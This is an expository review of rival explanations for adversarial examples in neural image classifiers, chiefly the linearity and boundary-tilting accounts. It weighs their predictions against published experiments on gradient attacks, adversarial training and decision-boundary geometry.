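# How well have the explanations of adversarial examples predicted what was found?

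## What are the rival explanations, and what counts as a successful prediction?

An adversarial example is an input that has been altered slightly and deliberately so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. In most of the research, the classifier is a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort photographs into classes, and the change is too slight for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled correctly, and used an optimisation procedure to find the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. In one published set, the altered photographs look just like the originals, but AlexNet labelled all of them as ostriches.

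Attacks on learning systems predate the 2013 result. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, date the first publication to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters by editing the e-mails. The 2013 result was surprising because the changes were so small and the classifiers otherwise so accurate. Researchers have disagreed about the cause ever since. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, reviewed the main explanations and found no consensus. Nearly all of them are consistent with the existence of adversarial examples, but they differ more in what they led people to expect next, so later findings can distinguish them.

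### Budgets, attacks and robust accuracy

An image here is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is a list of changes to those numbers, and the perturbation budget ε (epsilon) is the largest size of δ that the attacker may use. Most papers use one of two measures of size. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|, so an L-infinity budget limits the change to each number separately. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²), so an L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, which the attacker can concentrate on a few pixels or spread across the whole image.

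A 32 by 32 colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. The usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each input move up or down by up to eight of its 256 brightness levels. If every input moves by the full amount, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) gives the usual L2 budget for the same images, which limits this length, as 0.5. Spread evenly, that is about 2.3 brightness levels per input, but an attacker could also change a single input by half the distance from dark to fully bright.

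Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. With 17 permitted settings for each of 3,072 input values, the L-infinity box around a single image can hold about 10^3,780 different images, too many to check. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate, which a better attack may lower. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard around one fixed ensemble of attacks, AutoAttack, because researchers who tested their own defences kept overestimating their robustness.

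Most attacks use the gradient of the loss. The loss L measures how wrong the network's output is, and its gradient with respect to the input shows which way to push each pixel to make it worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Each input value moves by exactly ε, up or down. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, whenever a step takes the image outside the permitted range, moves it back to the nearest permitted point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with nearly the same loss, which led the researchers to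 conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

They also gave adversarial training its standard form. In adversarial training, a network learns from attacked inputs that are generated afresh as it trains. They wrote this as a nested problem, in which the trainer chooses network parameters θ to minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y). Here y is the correct label, and the attacker solves the inner problem by finding the maximum over every δ within the budget. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. For comparison, Salvatore and colleagues list an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy, and an adversarially trained network from 2023 with 71% robust accuracy.

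### Three meanings of a successful attack

A perturbed image x′ fools a classifier when the classifier doesn't give the answer it should, but theorists disagree about what that answer is. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions in the literature into three types. In these definitions, h is the classifier's label and c is the true label.

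- Changed prediction: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier changes its answer, right or wrong.
- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier is wrong about the image now in front of it.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier fails to recover the label of the original image.

The three definitions coincide if the classifier was right about x and the change is too small to alter the true class. Otherwise they can differ so much that the same classifier is very robust under one and fragile under another. Diochnos and colleagues worked through a case in which the inputs are random strings of bits and the correct answer is "yes" only if every bit in some set equals 1. Suppose the true rule checks 4 bits and the learned rule checks 100. By their formulas, an attacker needs about 50 flips on average to change the learned rule's prediction, since about half of its 100 bits start at 0 and all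 must become 1. But 5 flips are always enough to reach the error region, because switching on the few bits that the true rule checks makes the correct answer "yes" while the learned rule's prediction stays "no".

A theorem about one kind of attack may therefore not apply to another. A perfect classifier has no error region, so an error-region theorem cannot apply to it, however broadly the theorem covers classifiers that make some mistakes. A changed-prediction theorem can cover perfect classifiers, but it shows only that a nearby input gets a different answer, which may be the correct one for that input. The definition can also change within a paper. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) states its goal in terms of the error region and then defines robust learning by the label of the original input.

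Experiments on photographs mostly avoid this problem. The standard test counts an attack as successful when the network's label differs from that of the original image, which is the corrupted-instance definition, and at a perturbation size of 8/255 hardly anyone would say that the photograph now shows something else. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, therefore treat the three definitions as nearly equivalent in practice. Problems arise when someone applies a theorem about an abstract distribution to photographs without checking which definition the theorem uses.

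### The explanations

The first explanation was little more than an analogy. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" of the input space. In their account, the examples are so rare that random sampling almost never finds one, but so densely scattered that nearly every test image has one close by, like the rational numbers among the reals.

Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) proposed a simpler explanation, that networks are too linear. In a linear sum over n inputs with average weight size m, an attacker who changes every input by ε in its most damaging direction shifts the total by εmn. With the CIFAR-10 budget, that is about 96 times the average weight. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the angle of the decision boundary, the surface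 where the network switches from one class to another. They argued that it tilts towards the data manifold, the thin region of input space that natural images occupy, and so passes very close to the data along directions in which natural images hardly vary. Shamir and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, assumed only that a network divides a high-dimensional space into a bounded number of labelled regions, and from this derived attacks that alter only a few pixels.

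In a second family of explanations, adversarial examples arise from the demands of the task. In 2018 several groups, including those of Gilmer, Fawzi, Shafahi and Mahloujifar, argued from high-dimensional geometry. In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all points lie close to any set of appreciable probability (concentration of measure), so even a small region of errors is close to almost every point. The same year, Schmidt and colleagues pointed to a shortage of data. In a simple d-dimensional model where one example is enough for ordinary learning, robust learning needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as √d. Bubeck and colleagues proposed that there may be enough data but that the computation needed to use it is infeasible. Mądry and colleagues had already reported in 2017 that networks need far more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify clean images,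 so limited model size is another possible explanation.

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples come from non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the label on natural data, but a small perturbation can reverse their prediction. On this account, a network that learns them has made no mistake about the data, because the patterns are real evidence even though people cannot see them.

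In the remaining accounts, adversarial examples result from how networks are built and trained. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) observed that training data cover only the data manifold and so do not constrain the network's behaviour just off it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, developed a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues (2022) that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, and an attacker can add up many small interferences into a large one. Salvatore and colleagues (2026) measured the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for natural images of the class. They infer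 that any image must therefore lie close to every class.

### Four possibilities

Bubeck and colleagues set out four mutually exclusive reasons why every known classification algorithm is vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. One exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
3. The data would suffice, but finding it takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

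Each possibility after the first assumes that the earlier ones are false, so evidence against one favors the later ones. Bubeck and colleagues cite human vision as evidence against the first, since it seems to be robust and to make few errors. They argue against the second by proving that, under a common assumption about the data, a robust classifier can be learned from relatively few examples if one exists.

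| Explanation | Possibility | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional geometry | 1 | Good for theorems that cover every classifier |
| Too little data | 2 | Good |
| Too much computation | 3 | Good |
| Too little model capacity | 3 or 4 | Loose: a larger network may be all that is missing |
| Linearity, tilted boundaries | 4 | Fair: other models or training methods could avoid both |
| Off-manifold behaviour, superposition, oversized class regions | 4 | Fair |
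| Low-probability pockets | None | The account gives no mechanism |
| Bounded number of regions | None | Near 1, but only for networks and for changes to few pixels |
| Non-robust features | None | The source is in the data, the remedy in training |

Two of the explanations don't fit neatly under one possibility. The fragile-features explanation seems to fit the fourth, because a robust classifier that ignores those features may well exist, and there may be enough data and computing power to find it. But the algorithm has already done what its designers asked, which was to predict labels as accurately as it could, and a better algorithm for the same goal would pick up the same features. The linearity explanation belongs under the fourth possibility but also partly under the third, because Goodfellow and colleagues thought networks were linear because linear models are easy to train, and hoped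 that stronger optimisation methods would one day make less linear ones practical.

A paper can also fit a different explanation from the one it is known for. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to tell points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on a larger one, and found adversarial examples near most points. Bubeck and colleagues remark that a robust classifier for this task is easy to write down, since it need only measure a point's distance from the centre, yet people often cite the result as evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable.

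Several of the explanations can be true at once, whereas the possibilities exclude one another. Superposition could be how a network exploits fragile features, and a tilted boundary could result from too little data. A successful prediction by one explanation therefore does not necessarily count against the others.

### Scoring the predictions

Three questions decide what a prediction is worth.

A prediction counts most when someone stated it before the result was known, because explaining known facts is much easier than predicting new ones. Gorton and Lewis list six phenomena that superposition could explain, including the noise-like look of perturbations and the way adversarial examples carry over from one network to another. Other researchers had published all six by 2019, three years before Elhage and colleagues connected superposition to adversarial examples, so the list shows that the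 account is coherent but not that it predicted anything. Gorton and Lewis recognize this distinction, and claim credit "from a Popperian perspective" for a different finding, that robust networks have internal activations which are easier to decompose into separate features. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory gains support by making a prediction that could have turned out false. Salvatore and colleagues derived two predictions from their account and confirmed both on 18 networks, but the predictions first appeared in the same paper as the tests, so outsiders can't tell how much the data shaped the hypothesis. Such predictions count, but less than one that somebody else tested years later.

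*Did rival explanations expect the same thing?* The linear account implies that vulnerability should grow with the number of inputs, n, because the shift εmn grows with n. Concentration of measure implies the same growth, so observing it would confirm both predictions without favoring either account.

One criterion is whether the test measured what the explanation is about. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of FGSM as evidence that networks behave linearly, but a single gradient step can succeed on a quite nonlinear function if the gradient points roughly the right way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and found that an image and its FGSM counterpart did not fall within the same linear piece of the network's function. Robustness tests have a related problem, because a weak attack can make almost any proposed defense look successful.

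Each prediction gets one of four verdicts. It is *confirmed* if trained networks behaved as predicted on natural data, in a test that measured the right quantity. It is *partly confirmed* if the effect was in the predicted direction but was much smaller than the account requires, held only for some datasets or budgets, or appeared only in a toy task or through a proxy. It has *failed* if a fair test contradicted it, and it is *untested* if nobody has run a fair test. Accommodated facts get no verdict. A prediction shared by several accounts keeps its verdict but isn't evidence for one of those accounts over the others.

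Several of the explanations rely heavily on mathematical proofs, but a proof alone is not enough for a verdict on this scale. For example, Tanay and Griffin discuss the pockets analogy by defining a classifier that is meant to separate positive numbers from negative ones but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability one, so the classifier is practically never wrong, yet every number has errors arbitrarily close to it. This proves that a classifier can have the pockets Szegedy and colleagues described, but it proves nothing about neural networks. Tanay and Griffin ask why a network would learn such a strange rule. There is reason to doubt that one could, because an ordinary network's outputs vary continuously with the input, so wherever it is clearly wrong about one point, it is also wrong about a small neighbourhood around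 that point.

The more serious theorems have the same gap, though it is less obvious. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that linearity is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, and Bubeck and colleagues showed, on a classification task built for the purpose, that robust learning can be computationally intractable. Both results show that a mechanism is possible, but several mechanisms can each be sufficient, and any or none of them may be present in a trained network. Diochnos and colleagues state that the bounds proved up to 2018, including their own, apply to specific distributions and do not cover the distributions that generate images or voices.

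Two kinds of evidence can close the gap. One is a check that real data and real networks satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked the geometric theorems and found that real image classes occupy a much smaller part of the space than most of those theorems assume. The other is an experiment that changes the supposed cause, holds everything else as steady as possible, and tests whether vulnerability changes too. Gorton and Lewis did this in toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. When they raised or lowered superposition, vulnerability broadly rose or fell with it. They could not adjust superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier of practical size, so they could only make the network more robust and look for signs that superposition had fallen.

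## Are networks vulnerable because they are too linear, or because their boundaries lie too close to the data?

Both of these explanations start from the simplest kind of classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products to get a score, w·x, and chooses a class by comparing the score with a threshold. The shift of εmn on which Goodfellow and colleagues built their explanation follows directly from this. A perturbation η adds w·η to the score, and input number i contributes wᵢηᵢ to this sum. The contribution is largest when ηᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, so the most damaging perturbation is η = ε · sign(w). It moves the score by

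w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs.

Most of their tests used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each, and a budget of ε = 0.25 per pixel. If every weight has size m, an attacker can shift the score by 0.25 × 784 × m = 196m. Moving each pixel up or down by 0.25 at random typically shifts it by only 0.25 × √784 × m = 7m, because most of the changes cancel. For n inputs, choosing the signs deliberately therefore makes the shift √n times larger, which is 28 times for an MNIST digit and about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 photograph. One of their control experiments fits this calculation. Networks trained on digits with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits, about as many as a network trained without noise.

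A change of 0.25 shifts a pixel by about 64 of the 256 brightness levels, which anyone can see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the choice by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits easily. Even so, their MNIST figures come from much coarser attacks than the ones that made networks classify photographs as ostriches.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers had made deep networks nearly linear, though not completely so. Popular units such as rectified linear and maxout units compute functions made of linear pieces, and engineers tune the older sigmoid units to stay in the nearly linear middle of their range. If networks are almost linear within reach of a small perturbation, an attack designed for linear models should work on them, different networks should make the same mistakes, and strongly nonlinear models should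 resist the attack.

### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method treats the loss as a linear function of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues first tried it on a softmax classifier, which computes one linear score per digit and converts the scores into probabilities. A single step raised the error rate to 99.9%. A deep maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the attacked images when the attack changed each pixel by about a fifth of the pixels' standard deviation.

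These results bear out the prediction as Goodfellow and colleagues worded it. The same reasoning implies a stricter prediction: if the loss were linear throughout the permitted range, a single step would be the best possible attack, and further steps would not improve it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) published figures that test this in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, before and after fine-tuning it on adversarial examples. The DeepFool attack, in the second column, repeatedly estimates where the nearest boundary lies and steps towards it.

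| Accuracy under attack | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

Twenty small steps make the ordinary network misclassify nearly all of the images that it still classifies correctly after one large step, so its loss must curve considerably within four brightness levels of the original image. Against the fine-tuned network, one step works almost as well as twenty. The linear approximation therefore describes the robust network well and the vulnerable network badly, the opposite of what one would expect if excessive linearity caused the vulnerability.

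### Shared mistakes

Szegedy and colleagues had already found that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues added that the two networks often give it the same wrong label, and suggested that this happens because all of them resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. To check this, they made adversarial digits for the deep maxout network and tested them on two shallow models, the softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. The RBF network's units respond only to inputs close to a stored centre, so they behave quite differently from a linear score.

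When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. Both figures are well above the 11% or so expected from two models that spread their errors evenly and independently over the nine wrong digits, but the proper baseline is probably higher because models give some wrong answers more often than others. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed the maxout network random noise, 45.3% of the digits it predicted were 5s, and none were 8s.

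The gap between 84.6% and 54.3% is in the direction Goodfellow and colleagues predicted, but the 54.3% is harder to interpret. The RBF network also agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time, and they concluded that the RBF network must have a strong linear component too. On that reading, agreement with either a linear or a nonlinear model supports the hypothesis, so few results could count against it. They did acknowledge that the hypothesis does not explain all of the mistakes that carry over between models.

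### Nonlinear models

The claim with the most practical importance was that nonlinear models would resist attack, but the 2014 paper's evidence for it was thin. The RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, compared with 99.9% for the softmax classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune" because their confidence was low when they were wrong, averaging 1.2% on the mistaken digits and 60.6% on clean ones. Low confidence on errors is not the same as robust accuracy, and it helps only where a system can decline to answer. The attack also used a single gradient step, which suits a linear function but not a strongly curved one, so an attack with many steps might well have raised the 55.4%.

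A shallow RBF network is too limited for harder tasks, because it cannot recognise an object that has shifted or turned. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore tried deep RBF networks and other models with quadratic units. Every model nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its own training data. Other researchers later obtained robust RBF support vector machines on some datasets, but those are shallow models too. As of 2014, nobody had shown an accurate deep network whose robustness came from being less linear.

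The same paper tested two other proposed defenses, and neither worked. The first was generative training, in which a model learns what its inputs look like as well as how to label them, which might make attacked images easier to detect. A generative model called the MP-DBM misclassified 0.88% of clean digits and 97.5% of attacked ones, though Goodfellow and colleagues allowed that some other form of generative training might do better. The second was to average over several networks, in the hope that their individual errors would cancel out. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of attacked digits when the attack was designed against the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it was designed against only one member. The ensemble result is evidence against any explanation in which adversarial examples are accidents of one particular network.

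### More linear networks turned out to be more robust

A better test of whether nonlinearity protects came about almost by accident. Adversarial training is expensive because each training image needs its own attack, so engineers save money by using attacks with few steps. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, examined what such training does to a network. They defined a measure of nonlinearity, γ, as the largest error that the linear approximation makes anywhere within the budget:

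γ = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|

A network whose loss is exactly linear within the budget has γ = 0. Qin and colleagues trained copies of one large network on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 attack steps. γ was around 0.1 with four or more steps and around 10 with one or two. A network that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, so an error of 10 makes the gradient nearly useless for predicting the loss a few brightness levels away.

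Adversarial training that used little compute had therefore made networks highly nonlinear around each image, which is the remedy that follows from the linear account. These networks resist weak attacks but fail under strong ones. The adversarial examples still exist, but the loss surface is so contorted that an attack with few gradient steps doesn't find them. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation. It is also a reason to doubt an early success, in which Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on FGSM examples and cut its error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. They measured that improvement with FGSM, the same attack the network had been trained to withstand.

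Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explained why bending might hurt. They approximated the loss near an image by a quadratic function and asked how long a perturbation must be, in the L2 norm, to raise the loss by the amount c needed for a wrong answer. If g is the gradient and ν is the greatest curvature, the length is at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

and it equals this value when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the shortest successful perturbation has length 1 when there is no curvature. It shrinks to 0.5 at ν = 4 and to 0.25 at ν = 24. In the fine-tuned network the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature nearly coincided, with an average cosine of 0.90. The figure for the original network was 0.43, still far more than the 0.02 or so expected of two random directions.

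They then tried to produce robustness by reducing curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradient changes quickly around an image. A ResNet-18 trained this way kept 36.3% accuracy against 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 0.0% after ordinary training and 43.7% after adversarial training. Qin and colleagues retested the idea with stronger attacks. CURE reached 45.43% on a wider network and adversarial training reached 48.79%, while a penalty on both γ and the slope of the loss reached 51.13%. The network trained with the γ penalty also lost only about 3 points of accuracy between the weakest and strongest attacks in the comparison, while the adversarially trained network lost about 8.

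Because these experiments alter curvature itself, they are stronger evidence than the observation that robust networks are smooth. However, Qin and colleagues show that, under some approximations, a penalty on γ also limits the slope of the loss, so the benefit may not come entirely from linearity. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) provides supporting evidence from network design. It reports that units with gently curved response functions largely prevent robust overfitting, the tendency of adversarially trained networks to lose robustness on new images as training continues.

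Another result from Qin and colleagues helps to separate the part of the linear account that survives from the part that doesn't. For every perturbation δ within the budget,

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇L(x)| + γ

The first term on the right is the change that a linear approximation predicts. Its largest value is ε times the sum of the sizes of all the slopes, which is εmn again with slopes in place of weights. If γ is zero and the slopes are steep, linearity is enough to make the network vulnerable, as Goodfellow and colleagues described. But a guarantee of robustness requires both terms to be small, and adding nonlinearity only makes the second one larger.

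Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, can stay constant around each training image and still give different answers to different images. The function they had in mind is nonlinear across the input space as a whole but flat, and therefore linear, around each image. Robust networks are closer to this ideal than ordinary ones, so Goodfellow and colleagues were right to hope that deep networks could represent robust functions, but their explanation that ordinary networks are too linear at the scale of the perturbation fits the measurements poorly.

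### Pockets, or large regions?

The linear account did much better against the explanation it was meant to replace. If adversarial examples lay in the tiny pockets that Szegedy and colleagues suggested, an attacker would have to hit precise points, and there would be no reason for two networks to share them. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit along the FGSM direction and found that the wrong label, once it appeared, persisted over a wide range of ε. In their view, the direction matters much more than the exact point, and any large enough perturbation that points roughly along the gradient will fool the network.

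That experiment followed one line through the input space. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, explored many more directions. Starting from a CIFAR-10 test image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the network's answer, then repeatedly for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found. For each of the 100 images they tried, the search found 50 such directions, the limit they had set. An L2 perturbation of 0.5 along any one of the first ten directions reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 to zero. A perturbation half as long left 1.91% accuracy along the first direction and 10.48% along the tenth. In the ordinary network, even the fiftieth perturbation was hard to see.

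Paiton and colleagues also sampled random mixtures of these directions and found that the boundary was usually close along the mixtures too, with its distance growing smoothly and slowly as they added directions. They could count only the mixtures that reached the boundary before a pixel left its valid range, which for the ordinary network could be as few as 40% of them. Still, a region that extends in dozens of independent directions is not an isolated pocket, and they say that their findings contradict the idea of isolated adversarial examples.

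As Paiton and colleagues say, this supports Goodfellow and colleagues' account of broad adversarial regions, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network is nearly linear. A linear classifier with ten classes has only nine flat boundaries around any image, one for each wrong class. After the search had found at most nine independent directions, every remaining direction would run parallel to all nine boundaries and never reach them (leaving aside the limits on pixel values). Fifty short directions therefore require boundaries that curve around the image. Paiton and colleagues found such curvature, and found that adversarial training flattens the boundaries and moves them farther from the image. With perturbations of length 0.5, their adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 65.4% accuracy along the nearest direction and 87.2% along the tenth.

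### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin rejected the linear account before any of these measurements existed. They first objected to the formula εmn. The shift that an attacker can cause grows with n, but so does the clean score w·x if the weights and pixels keep the same statistics, so the ratio between them stays the same. When they enlarged MNIST digits to 200 by 200 pixels, the change needed for the attack was just as visible as before. But the strength of this objection depends on what the extra inputs contain. Enlarging an image mostly repeats pixels it already has, so the evidence for the correct class grows as fast as the shift. If the new inputs had little to do with the class, their contributions to the clean score would partly cancel, and the score would grow more slowly than the shift.

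Their second objection was a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. They generated 100 by 100 pixel images in which the left half is random noise and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, learned weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. Suppose each of the 5,000 weights on the right is m. A black half then scores 0, a white half scores 5,000m, and the threshold is 2,500m. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.25 can shift the score by 1,250m. That is a huge shift by the standard of the εmn argument, but its effect depends on how far the data lie from the boundary, and here it covers only half the distance. To reach the threshold, the attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, and a person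 would then be undecided too.

Their own account is about that distance. Their baseline was the nearest-centroid classifier, whose boundary lies halfway between the average images of the two classes. They measured how far the boundary of another linear classifier tilts from that baseline. If the tilted boundary still passes through the midpoint, its distance from each class average is proportional to the cosine of the tilt angle, so a tilt close to 90 degrees brings the boundary very close to the data.

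Such a tilt need not ruin the classifier. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 along one axis and one millionth along a second. Tanay and Griffin calculated that tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees along the second axis changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. By the cosine rule, the same tilt cuts the distance from a class average to the boundary to about a sixth. Test images hardly vary along the second axis either, so test accuracy hardly reveals the tilt.

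Tanay and Griffin blamed the boundary's tilt on overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training examples. They replaced 5% of the images in their half-black, half-white task with pure noise. When a support vector machine was allowed some training errors, its boundary tilted by only about 3% of a right angle. When it had to get every training image right, the tilt was 97%, because it could separate the noise images only by using directions in which the other images barely differ. The perturbations that then fooled it were faint and looked like random noise, much like those that fool deep networks.

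They trained classifiers to tell 3s from 7s in real digit data, varying the strength of regularisation, a penalty that discourages complicated solutions. As they weakened it, the tilt rose from about 5% to 92% of a right angle, and the weights moved from directions in which digits vary a lot to directions in which they vary little. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. They hypothesised from this that the adversarial examples of deep networks have the same origin, and that suitable regularisation might remove them.

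However, regularisation stopped working when they rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training, a common preparatory step. The tilt reached 95% of a right angle, yet test error fell to 1.2%. A classifier that does better on new digits is not overfitting in the usual sense. Perhaps the low-variance directions contain some information about the digit, in which case using them can improve accuracy.

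Goodfellow and colleagues had already argued against overfitting as a cause, since accidental errors should differ between networks, but adversarial examples carry over from one network to another. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, replied that overfitting need not be random, because networks trained on the same images by the same procedure can learn the same accidental errors. They also trained linear models on 3s and 7s and found that the model most accurate on clean digits was also the most vulnerable to attack. This is compatible with boundary tilting, though the vulnerability again came without any loss of test accuracy.

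For deep networks, the evidence on regularisation is mixed. Goodfellow and colleagues found that generic methods such as dropout did little to improve robustness, and that weight decay either stopped the network from learning or had no benefit. CURE and the penalty on γ are regularisers that work well, but they act on curvature. A flat boundary can still be tilted, so their success doesn't show that tilt was the problem.

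The other half of the tilting account, that vulnerability follows directions in which the data hardly vary, has indirect support. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, tested whether the distance from images to the boundary predicts how well a network will do on new images. In many cases, a large distance was not associated with a low error rate. A distance measure that used an approximation of the data manifold predicted performance better than any other measure based on distance to the boundary. These results would be expected if a boundary can lie close to the data, in directions in which natural images hardly vary, without much effect on accuracy.

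*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) found that the stronger the attack used in adversarial training, the closer the network's adversarial examples lie to the manifold of natural images. The paper conjectures that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along directions in which the data vary little. That would explain the finding, but a change in where the adversarial examples lie is only indirect evidence that the boundary's angle changed.

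### On and off the data manifold

In 2021 Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed the dimpled manifold model, a close relative of the tilting account. They described training in two phases. In the first, which is faster, the decision boundary moves until it lies almost along the manifold of training images. In the second, it forms shallow dimples that leave each training image on the correct side. An image at the bottom of a shallow dimple is close to the boundary in the direction perpendicular to the manifold, but far from it in directions along the manifold. The model therefore predicts that ordinary adversarial perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the manifold, and that perturbations confined to the manifold must be much larger.

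Shamir and colleagues reported that their results on artificial and natural images were consistent with this. Stutz, Hein and Schiele had found something similar in 2018. Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold in their experiments, which included an artificial dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They still found adversarial examples when they forced the attack to stay on the manifold, but these behaved like ordinary test errors. Training on them improved accuracy on clean images.

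The second finding limits what any off-manifold account can explain. If every adversarial example lay off the manifold, a defender could move each incoming image back to the nearest natural one before classifying it. Galloway and colleagues recount that Gu and Rigazio trained a network to reconstruct clean images from attacked ones and corrected 90% of the errors, but that an attack on this network and the classifier together easily defeated the defence. Defense-GAN, a later defence of the same type, is vulnerable to attacks that search for adversarial examples on the manifold. In the artificial data of Gilmer and colleagues, which come from two concentric spheres, the adversarial points lie exactly on the spheres.

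Nobody knows the true manifold of photographs, so researchers approximate it with a generative model or with the directions in which a set of images varies most. A perturbation that looks perpendicular to the approximation may lie partly along the true manifold. The usual drawing of the dimpled manifold, with a sheet of images and a boundary just above it, also makes the geometry look simpler than it is. A single smooth boundary would be close to an image in one direction, but Paiton and colleagues found at least 50 directions in which the boundary was close.

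### Verdicts

| Account | Prediction | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | One gradient step causes many errors | Confirmed | Error rates of 87% to 99.9% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Linearity | Further steps add little | Failed | Ordinary network: 38.0% accuracy after one step, 0.2% after twenty |
| Linearity | Models agree on the wrong class | Partly confirmed | 84.6% agreement between maxout and softmax, but only on digits |
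| Linearity | Less linear networks resist better | Failed | Robust deep networks are more linear around each image, and penalties on nonlinearity add robustness |
| Pockets | Adversarial examples are isolated | Failed | Short perturbations in 50 independent directions for every image tested |
| Tilting | Vulnerability follows low-variance directions | Partly confirmed | Direct measurements in linear classifiers, indirect ones in deep networks |
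| Tilting | Regularisation removes the vulnerability | Partly confirmed | Worked for linear classifiers on raw pixels; generic methods failed in deep networks |
| Dimpled manifold | Perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the manifold | Partly confirmed | Holds for known artificial manifolds and for approximations of natural ones |

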